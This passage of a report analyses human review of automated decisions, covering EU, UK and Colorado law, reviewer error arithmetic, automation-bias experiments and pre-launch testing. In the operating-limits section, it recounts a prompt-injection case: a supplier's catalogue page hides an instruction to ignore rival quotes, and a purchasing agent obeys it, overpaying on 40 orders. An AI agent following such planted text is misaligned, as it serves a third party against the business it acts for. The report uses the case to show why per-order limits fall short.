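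Such a right might have stopped Robodebt early. The department could have obtained the payslips for a few hundred files and compared the real debts with those calculated by averaging income, but it launched the online system without properly evaluating its pilot. In the Dutch case, comparing selection rates by descent would have exposed the disparity. Human officials were present throughout the Dutch scandal but did not prevent it.

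Huq's right is difficult to enforce. A claimant knows whether a person has heard her, but she cannot tell from her own letter whether a model is well calibrated, because that depends on what happened to thousands of others. Even with the tax authority's cooperation, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a public body, needed about five months to get its first set of data. A single parent with a debt could hardly have obtained that data, so the right needs an auditor who acts without waiting for a complaint.

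Calibration also has to be tested against a known outcome. A lender eventually learns whether its borrowers repaid, and a welfare agency can check an estimate against payslips. But no later event shows whether a parent who forgot a signature deserved leniency. Where the law leaves that kind of judgement open, nobody can demonstrate that a machine gets it right more often than an official would, so Huq's comparison cannot be made.

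## What the law counts as human involvement

Legislators have mostly passed general laws that attach duties to certain decisions in every sector. These duties are narrower than a right to a human decision or Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision, and a company often avoids them if a person took enough part in the decision. The European Union, Britain and the American states differ on how much is enough, so a loan refusal can be unlawful in one place and require only a letter in another.

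### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The article is worded as a right "not to be subject to" such decisions, but the Court of Justice of the European Union treats it as a ban, so a company can break it even if nobody objects.

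A company may let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person affected, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

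Article 22 applies only when software decides alone. Suppose a bank's software scores each applicant and recommends approval or refusal, and a clerk who sees only the score and the recommendation confirms every one. If her click counts as human involvement, the applicant loses both the protection of the ban and the right to contest the refusal, which would have applied without the clerk. A law limited to software acting alone therefore gives companies a reason to add a clerk who only confirms what the software recommends. At ten seconds per decision, four clerks can confirm 10,000 decisions a day, whereas five-minute reviews would take 104 clerks.

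European data protection authorities warned in 2018 guidelines that a company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. But the guidelines don't bind courts, and a refused applicant cannot see how long the reviewer looked at her file.

### SCHUFA: treating the score as the decision

In OQ's case, decided on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice held that the score itself counts as the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract, even if a clerk makes the final decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases where the applicant has a poor score.

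The Court's main concern was the information that would fall into the gap between SCHUFA and the lender. If only the lender had taken a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ any information about the logic behind it. The lender would have owed her that information but could not have supplied it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. (What a lender or scoring company must explain is a matter for the rules on credit.)

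On this reasoning, Article 22 applies even though the clerk confirms every score. Because the bank follows the score each time, the company that produced it needs one of the article's exceptions. The Court left the German court to decide whether German law supplied one.

The judgment is less helpful where the clerk occasionally disagrees with the score. The Court gave no figure for "strongly", so a lender whose staff depart from the score in one case out of ten can argue that it is only one factor among several. The judgment also concerned a score from an outside company. A bank that scores applicants with its own software holds all the information itself, so the gap in protection that troubled the Court does not arise. A court might still treat the bank's internal score as the decision, but the bank could reply that its clerk decided, and the court would then have to consider whether her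 click amounted to real human involvement.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which software may decide alone. The new text would also clarify that a contract can justify an automated decision even if a person could have taken it. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came out of a companion proposal, amended the AI Act but did not change Article 22.

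### Britain: permission with safeguards

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Article 22 banned significant decisions made by software alone, with some exceptions. The new articles generally allow them, but a company must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter conditions remain for sensitive data.

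Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, explains the phrase in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which was still a draft when updated on 31 March. A reviewer should assess every decision while it can still be changed, have the authority to alter it, understand how the system works and where it fails, and take into account the data behind the result. If a bank has analysts check one refusal in ten, the other nine are still solely automated. Designing the system beforehand or typing in the data does not count as involvement in its decisions.

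The clerk who confirms every score fails this test, even if her contract gives her full authority to overrule the software, because she does not consider the applicant's data. The consequence is milder than in the EU, however, because the bank can go on refusing loans automatically as long as it provides the safeguards. British firms therefore have less reason to hire a token reviewer, but applicants also have less protection.

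One of the ICO's examples suggests that the standard is not very demanding. In it, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the attendance data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, although nothing in the example indicates that the manager asked the employee for an explanation.

The draft also narrows what counts as a decision. The ICO's view is that a system does not make a decision if it merely applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. The ICO presumably wants to exclude trivial transactions, but a lender that automatically rejects everyone below a fixed income might claim the same exemption. An agency that divided annual earnings by 26, as in Robodebt, might claim it too, although the ICO lists benefits, tax liabilities and penalties among the decisions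 with legal effects. Ministers can specify by regulation, under Article 22D, which cases do and do not involve a person meaningfully.

California's rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027, also depend on the quality of the review. They apply only where technology substantially replaces human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they do not cover a business if its reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and can change the decision on that basis. A business covered by the rules must generally offer people either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

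### The EU AI Act: a duty to supervise

The AI Act's oversight duties depend on what a system is for and apply whether or not a person takes part in the decision. Its high-risk uses include assessing creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. A system with a listed use can be exempt if it does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task, but this exemption does not cover systems that profile people. Credit scoring is profiling, so adding a clerk to the process does not exempt a credit-scoring system.

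Article 14 concerns the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
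- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, and the duties scale with the risk and the setting.

Article 26 requires a deployer, such as a bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The bank must also follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

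Neither article requires a person to approve each decision, so someone on the loop can be enough. In the clerk's case, a regulator could conclude that the bank had appointed someone without the training or time for oversight, or that the provider had built a screen that hid what she needed to see. Either company could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A fine would not reopen the refused application. Apart from a right to an explanation and the possibility of a complaint, the applicant gets little from these articles.

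Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the start of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and employment. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices and toys, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to slow progress on the technical standards that companies need in order to comply.

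A listed system on the market before 2 December 2027 will have to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A bank that buys a scoring system in November 2027 and leaves it largely unchanged could therefore use it for years without an overseer who meets Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

### Colorado: did the output influence the decision?

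In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI in important decisions about people, but repealed it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, on 14 May 2026. According to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, the replacement dropped requirements that companies take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, run risk management programmes, carry out impact assessments and report to the attorney general.

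Those duties would have required companies to examine a whole system before anyone complained about it. They were the closest Colorado came to the kind of check that Huq's right depends on. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the abandoned requirements burdensome in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), and critics had said from the start that the old law was too complex.

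Most of the remaining requirements apply after a refusal. The company must announce beforehand that it uses the technology, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the outcome is adverse, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. The applicant can then ask the company to correct inaccurate data, but not the score itself, and can request "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's output. The company owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), a company that declines on that ground must support its refusal with specific evidence.

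Colorado's act covers any output that "materially influences" a decision about someone's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. An output does so if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking the person. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) concludes that the act has no categorical exception for human review. Adding a human reviewer therefore does not by itself exempt a company, which would have to show that the output had little or no effect on the decision.

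The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, put two standards up for comment on when an output influences a decision enough to count under the law. The first would have counted every output with more than a trifling effect, even if other factors played a larger part. The second would have excluded an output if independent information played a significantly larger role. Under either standard, if the decision-maker saw a score and the decision matched it, the score would have counted unless the company proved otherwise. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, judged that companies would find it easier to avoid coverage under the second standard.

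Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that a revised draft of 6 October kept the presumption and took evidence from both lists. A bank could rebut the presumption by showing that the clerk had not consulted the score, or that she had analysed substantial primary evidence herself and had the expertise and authority to decide differently. Internal instructions telling staff to treat the score as authoritative would weigh against the bank, as would a score built from data that no clerk could reasonably review.

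The clerk who confirms every score is an easy case because the bank has no evidence that she uses independent judgement. The applicant is therefore entitled to the letter and may request a real review. The department adopted its final rules on 19 November. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) says they cover outputs that the decision-maker reviews, outputs that narrow what she considers, and outputs that determine the decision without meaningful human involvement.

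Cases in which a person also reviews the evidence carefully are harder. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) describes an example from the October draft in which the presumption applied to an employer's tool that scores candidates for promotion, even if the manager also interviewed everyone and read their files. Business groups objected, and Jordan Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the department to narrow the presumption to the wording of the act (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Participants at the October public hearing argued over cases where the software and an independent reviewer reach the same result, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026).

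The critics have a point about single cases. Suppose the software and a careful clerk working from payslips are each right about 95 applicants in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905). A colleague who copies the score will always agree with the software, so one matching decision is only weak evidence of which of the two made it.

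Overrule rates over a day's work would distinguish the two clerks far better than a comparison of one decision with one score. At five minutes a file, the careful clerk handles 96 applications a day and should disagree with the software about nine times. The chance that she never disagrees all day is below one in 10,000. The bank has the overrule rates and the applicant does not, which is a good reason to make the bank prove that its clerk was independent. The act requires companies to keep, for at least three years, the records needed to demonstrate compliance.

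Colorado's test for when its act applies is the hardest of these to evade with a token reviewer, but the act's protections are modest. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before suing. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the work in the first year, assuming it needs 0.4 of a full-time post. Health providers and insurers are largely exempt. The list of covered decisions includes public benefits, but the department stated in October that the act does not apply to state and local governments. People pursued by a Colorado agency under a scheme like Robodebt would therefore have no rights under the act.

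### The dispute over federal pre-emption

It is uncertain whether state laws like Colorado's will survive. Federal law can override state law on the same subject (pre-emption), but this generally takes an act of Congress or an agency rule made under one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their federal funding. The order named Colorado's 2024 act as an example of the problem. The order could not repeal the act, and on 1 December 2026 Barnes & Thornburg wrote that American employers still faced a patchwork of state rules, with no uniform federal framework for AI at work.

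Supporters of pre-emption argue that a company selling one product nationwide should not have to follow 50 sets of state rules, and that the cost falls hardest on small firms. State rules do conflict. For example, an employer whose manager properly reviews each AI ranking can be covered by Colorado's rules but not California's. The executive order added that a ban on algorithmic discrimination may force AI models to produce false results to avoid different outcomes for different groups.

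Opponents reply that a moratorium would remove people's existing protection without replacing it with a federal one. EPIC reports that 40 state attorneys general opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium, including Colorado's Phil Weiser, while Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, supported it. The patchwork argument would be stronger if it came with a federal standard. Even without one, a company can avoid much of the complexity by following the strictest state's rules everywhere, though it would bear the cost of doing so.

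The most immediate threat to Colorado's act is a lawsuit based directly on the Constitution. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that the 2024 act violated freedom of speech and equal protection, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. The new act dropped many of the provisions that xAI challenged, which may make some or all of its claims moot. But if xAI won on free speech grounds, the ruling could limit Congress as well as the states, because the First Amendment binds both.

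Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules, until about 17 December, to seek an injunction, and that it may choose not to. Under a court order the state agreed to, the attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's motion. Davis Wright Tremaine quotes the order, which also protects companies from later action over anything they do before that date. If the judge ruled on 1 March 2027, the attorney general could never pursue a bank for violations up to 15 March, even though the act would have been in effect since 1 January.

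## Why human reviewers miss errors, and when they help

A reviewer can correct a system's wrong decisions, but she can also reverse right ones. Whether she helps overall depends on how often she does each and how often the system is wrong. Laws that require meaningful review assume that she will help if she is trained and has the authority to change decisions.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a system makes N decisions and gets a share e of them wrong. A person reviews them all. She catches and corrects a share c of the wrong decisions, and she wrongly reverses a share r of the right ones. Of the system's Ne errors, Ne(1 − c) get past her, and she adds N(1 − e)r errors of her own. The number of errors after review is therefore

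N[e(1 − c) + (1 − e)r].

Without her there would have been Ne errors, so review helps only if e·c is greater than (1 − e)·r.

This condition fails easily. Suppose N is 10,000 and e is 2%, so the system makes 200 errors. A reviewer who catches 30% of them removes 60 and leaves 140. If she also wrongly reverses 3% of the 9,800 correct decisions, she adds 294 errors and the total rises to 434. If she wrongly reverses only 0.3%, she adds about 29 and the total falls to about 169. She breaks even if she wrongly reverses roughly 0.6%, or one in every 163 correct decisions.

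The reviewer who reverses 3% of correct decisions would leave people worse off even if she caught all 200 of the system's errors, because she would add 294 of her own. She would help with a worse system. If it were wrong 20% of the time, she would cut the errors from 2,000 to 1,640 while still catching only 30% of them. She helps less as the system improves, and once its error rate drops below about 9%, she adds more errors than she removes.

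The formula also applies to the careful clerk who works from payslips and, like the software, is right about 95 times in 100. If her judgement always replaces the software's, she corrects 475 of its 500 errors but makes 475 new ones. She would pass any legal test of independent review, but the bank's decisions would be no more accurate.

This comparison counts all errors equally, and people may reasonably disagree with that. Suppose the 10,000 decisions are all loan refusals. Each refusal the reviewer rightly overturns helps someone who should have had a loan, and each one she wrongly overturns gives a loan to someone who won't repay. Anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a bad loan would find even the 3% reviewer just worth having, because her 60 corrections would count as 300, against 294 bad loans.

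### What experiments have found

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured how often people catch errors and how often they reject correct results in a low-stakes task. They asked 2,784 American crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand and knew which ones were wrong. Each person checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which had a wrong figure.

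Participants caught 82% of errors such as confused digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the rules on which emissions count, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. In one table the AI's figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with a technical distinction, and only 21% of participants accepted it. A single catch rate for human review is therefore of little use unless we also know what kinds of error the system makes.

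More than half of the scored figures were wrong, far more than in most working systems, and a reviewer who meets one error in 50 files may be less alert. The participants were also not professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used experts on tasks resembling their own work, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. Laboratory findings probably overstate how readily professionals defer to a machine.

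A study of soldiers in training provides some support for this. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Counting only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimate that these rates were 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets.

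The cadets had received training in AI and in military decisions, but they also did better than the public in the practice rounds and took the test in 2025, three years later. Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have proved that training made the difference. They also report that about 45% of trials in both groups ended with someone failing to follow correct advice. That figure appears to include people who had no reason to switch because their first answer was already right, so it is a poor measure of how often people reject good advice.

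A larger experiment with professionals found that people can largely ignore an AI and still absorb its biases. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran it at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and reported it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. One model, called generic, used gender and nationality among other data, and favoured men strongly and Germans more mildly. The other, called fair, used neither gender nor nationality.

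Next, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third worked alone, a third saw the fair model's recommendations and a third saw the generic model's. The researchers warned the generic model's group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave each characteristic.

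The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Even when a model rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The models still changed the outcome. Professionals working alone somewhat favoured women, while those using the fair model showed no gender preference and those using the generic model favoured men. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair model did not remove bias by nationality.

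Gaudeul and colleagues attribute the low compliance to algorithm aversion, a distrust of a machine's advice even when the advice is good. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either model every time. If a reviewer's reversals are unrelated to whether the system is right, c equals r in the formula, and she reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than half the time. The experiment used artificial tasks and small payments, so the effect sizes may not carry over to a bank. But the participants did this kind of work for a living, and the warning about discrimination did not protect the applicants.

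*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies, in which people working with AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, and there were gains in tasks that involved creating something. Adding a person lowered performance where the AI was better than people and raised it where the AI was not. The formula predicts this pattern if reviewers keep reversing correct decisions at a similar rate as the system improves.

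### Why reviewers go wrong

Deferring to a system that is usually right is sensible, but it is a poor way to find the system's mistakes. If 2% of decisions are wrong, a reviewer who always agrees will be right in 49 files out of 50. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more errors of deference with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. In the emissions trial, people who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, mainly because they missed fewer errors. Paying a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no difference, so the problem was probably not laziness.

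Police officers also defer to computers. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes a study of live face recognition in London in which officers judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

Agreeing with a system takes less work than disagreeing, because a reviewer can agree with one click but may have to find the right answer and write a justification to disagree. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this extra work by requiring half of their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These participants rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. More than half of the figures were wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy did not suffer. In a system that is rarely wrong, the extra work might even improve the results, because most of the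 harm there comes from reviewers rejecting correct answers. It would not help a reviewer who has only seconds per file, as in the disputes over American insurers' refusals of care.

Reviewers may have the power on paper to overrule a system but little practical freedom to use it. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre experiment, 13 of the professionals saw their role as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. If a bank tells its clerks to trust the score, a clerk who sees that a score is unfair has to disobey the bank to override it.

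Fear of blame pushes reviewers towards whichever mistake is harder to trace to them. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. A loan clerk who lets a wrong refusal stand has followed the system's recommendation, but if she overrides it and the borrower defaults, she can be blamed for the loan. In criminal courts, fear of blame can instead lead judges to reject the system's advice. Green reports that American judges often overrule a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant, and that they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. One plausible reason for the detentions is that a judge may face public anger if a released defendant commits a crime, while nobody can show that a detained defendant would not have committed one.

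A reviewer can take the blame for a failure even when she had no real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. Blaming the human closest to the failure shields the system and the company that designed it. After the 2018 Uber crash, for example, prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the company. An employer that adds a reviewer to take the blame benefits whether or not she catches errors, so it has little reason to measure how many she catches.

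### Designs that make review better

The EU AI Act requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, suggests that the wording is mild because the science on the bias's causes and remedies is unsettled. Awareness alone did little in the Joint Research Centre experiment, so most proposals change the reviewer's task.

The bank could have the reviewer decide before she sees the system's output, as Kahn and colleagues had their participants do. Their study had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so it doesn't show how much the order matters. The statistical argument for deciding first is that the reviewer is then less likely to repeat the system's mistakes, and the bank learns something when she disagrees.

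A third person, also right 95% of the time, could decide whenever the software and the careful clerk disagree. If all three make unrelated mistakes, the software and the clerk agree on 9,050 of 10,000 applications and are both wrong on 25 of these. The third person decides the other 950 and gets about 48 wrong. The total is about 73 errors, compared with 500 for the software alone. At five minutes a file, this takes about 114 reviewers instead of 104, so nearly all the staff time goes to the first independent review. But if the software and the clerk both rely on the same incorrect credit file, they will agree on the wrong answer and the third person will never see the case.

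Another design plants known errors among the real files. Beck and colleagues suggest this to check whether reviewers notice the errors, and to adapt the task if they don't. A bank that planted 100 wrong decisions and saw its clerks catch 30 could estimate their catch rate at roughly 21% to 39%. To measure mistaken reversals, it would also need known correct decisions, and many more of them, because the rates that matter are so low. Among 1,000 correct files, a clerk with a 0.3% rate would reverse about three and a clerk with a 3% rate about 30. To learn the system's own error rate, the bank would have to re-examine a random sample of its decisions thoroughly. It could then put its own numbers into the formula. The planted files must resemble real errors, since clerks who reliably spot swapped digits may still miss a misapplied rule.

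Beck and colleagues also propose having some people judge whether results are right and others correct the ones flagged as wrong. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest designing the process so that people override only on factors that only a human can judge, which should reduce mistaken reversals. The professionals they interviewed complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. None of these proposals has comparable trial evidence yet.

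Explanations have been tested more, with disappointing results. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, had 48 American non-experts decide whether to grant parole to people described in adapted court records. In varying order, each participant worked alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the charts. Participants were right about 60% of the time in all three conditions. The charts did not significantly reduce how often participants agreed with the AI, and they made the tool harder to use.

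The study is weak evidence that the charts made anyone fairer. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and on white candidates was 27 percentage points alone, 17 with the AI and 11 with the chart, and the gap between men and women narrowed similarly. But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. An unbiased participant who was right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the unequal numbers, but the measured gaps are about what chance would produce.

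Better interfaces can make reviewing more bearable. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight university tutors who checked an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The tutors found the work repetitive and lonely. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made it more interesting, and a tool for sharing cases gave them a sense of community. But they still doubted that their corrections mattered, with some reason, since the corrections were used to update the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't give reviewers influence they lack. The study did not measure whether the changes helped the tutors catch more errors.

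### Institutional oversight

Green opposes treating a human reviewer as the main safeguard. In his survey of 41 policies on government algorithms, 20 restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. He thinks they also do harm, because the promise of a reviewer makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shifts the blame to the junior official who uses it.

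He proposes institutional oversight instead, for algorithms in high-stakes government decisions. The agency must first justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency may not use it, with or without a reviewer. If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it must produce evidence that the oversight works and that the algorithm improves officials' decisions. It must then publish the justification and may not use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved it.

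This would make an agency find out its reviewers' catch and reversal rates before launch. Robodebt's designers, for instance, would have had to defend income averaging in public instead of leaving it out of their cabinet proposal.

Green may be too pessimistic about reviewers. He notes that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and the studies of experts and cadets are more favourable than those of crowdworkers. His proposal allows for this, since an agency could show that its reviewers are good. A harder objection is that the proposal places the burden of proof only on the algorithm. While an agency gathers its evidence, officials keep deciding cases by hand, and nobody requires them to prove that they are accurate or fair. Aziz Huq's comparison between machines and the officials they would replace also applies to this delay.

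Public approval also does little to protect unpopular groups. Voters who want welfare fraud punished might have approved Robodebt, at least while it promised large savings. The written justification is only as reliable as the officials who write it, and Robodebt's officials misled the Ombudsman, so somebody independent would need access to the data. Public approval also has no obvious equivalent for a private lender, whose customers have no vote on its scoring model.

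Approval also happens before the system is in use. A provider may update the software a month later, and reviewers who caught most planted errors in a pilot may catch fewer after a year of agreeing with the system. An agency would have to repeat its measurements for as long as it used the system, and anyone who received a wrong decision in the meantime would still need a way to appeal.

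## Safeguards that do not need a person at every decision

Suppose a bank wants software to decide all 10,000 loan applications it receives each day, with nobody reading most of them. The bank can test the software before launch, restrict what it may decide, check samples of its work, hear appeals and pay for the harm the software causes. Each of these safeguards misses some kinds of error.

### Approval before use

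Before launch, the bank or its regulator decides whether to allow the software. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) argues that reviewers should first exclude any use that violates people's minimum rights, however accurate the software is, and only then compare the remaining options on performance. Robodebt would have failed the first step, because averaged income could not lawfully establish a debt.

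A fundamental rights impact assessment sets out in writing how a system could affect rights such as privacy and equal treatment. Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend one before any high-risk system goes live. The EU AI Act requires one from public bodies and banks that score credit, among others. Canada's federal government scores a similar assessment and uses the result to determine the safeguards.

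The software also needs a test, and a good average result can hide a serious weakness. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a separate pass mark for each critical kind of error in software that reads bank statements and invoices. Software that often mistakes money going out for money coming in fails, even if it reads almost everything else correctly. The people responsible must set the pass marks before they see results, and must run the final test on cases that nobody used to tune the software. The framework is theoretical, and Lonkar reports no trial of it.

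A test in which the software makes no errors proves less than it seems to. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random, independent cases contain no error is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit on p, with 95% confidence, is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when no cases of a side effect occur in a drug trial.

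Testing 250 cases without an error shows only that the true error rate is probably under 1.2%. At that rate the bank could make 120 wrong decisions a day. Software that is wrong 1% of the time would get through 250 cases without an error about 8 times in 100. To show that the rate is probably under 0.1%, the bank needs about 3,000 cases without an error (Lonkar's exact figure is 2,995). To be 95% confident about five separate pass marks together, it must test each at 99% confidence, which takes about 4,600 such cases.

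Even 3,000 cases may be too few if they are not independent. Suppose the test files include payslips from only 100 employers, and the software reads each employer's layout either always correctly or always wrongly. The bank then effectively has 100 cases, and the limit is 3%. The rule also applies separately to each group of people, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. If 150 of the 3,000 applicants are recent immigrants, a test with no errors shows only that the error rate for recent immigrants is probably under 2%.

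A finding of no errors also depends on how well the checkers looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point about every claim that a drug is safe. In the emissions experiment, people caught only 31% of the errors that involved applying a rule. If the bank's checkers are no better, 3,000 cases with no errors found put the upper limit on the rate of such errors at about 0.32%, three times the figure the bank would report.

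A bank can reduce the risk of a misleading test by launching the software in stages. Lonkar describes four: measuring the software, having people verify its critical results, letting it decide selected low-risk cases, and automating decisions within a defined scope. At each stage, the bank needs enough clean cases to support the error rate it is willing to accept, and it should repeat the test whenever the provider changes the software. Utah's pilot of automated prescription renewals also moves through stages.

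### Operating limits

Operating limits restrict a system to the conditions, cases and actions it has been tested for. A bank, for example, might let its software decide only on loans under £10,000 to existing customers. A separate program can enforce these limits by checking each decision before it takes effect.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) gives an example of a spending limit that fails. A manufacturer authorises an AI agent to reorder supplies, up to 50,000 rupees an order. A seller hides an instruction in its catalogue page to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and buys from that seller 40 times at 20% above the market price before the monthly review.

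The agent never exceeds its limit of 50,000 rupees per order, the only limit the manufacturer set. If every order is for the full amount, the manufacturer spends 2 million rupees, of which about 333,000 is overcharge. A cap on total spending, or a check against the last price paid, would have reduced the loss.

Limiting a system to certain conditions also requires a way to detect when those conditions no longer hold. The EDPS recalls a fatal crash in 2016 in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. A rule restricting such a system to good visibility does not help if the system cannot detect poor visibility. Limits on loan size or customer type are easier to enforce because the bank can read both from the file.

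### When to send a case to a person

Whether it is worth escalating a case to a person depends on how likely the software is to be wrong, how likely the reviewer is to catch the error, and how much the error would cost. The bank should escalate a case when

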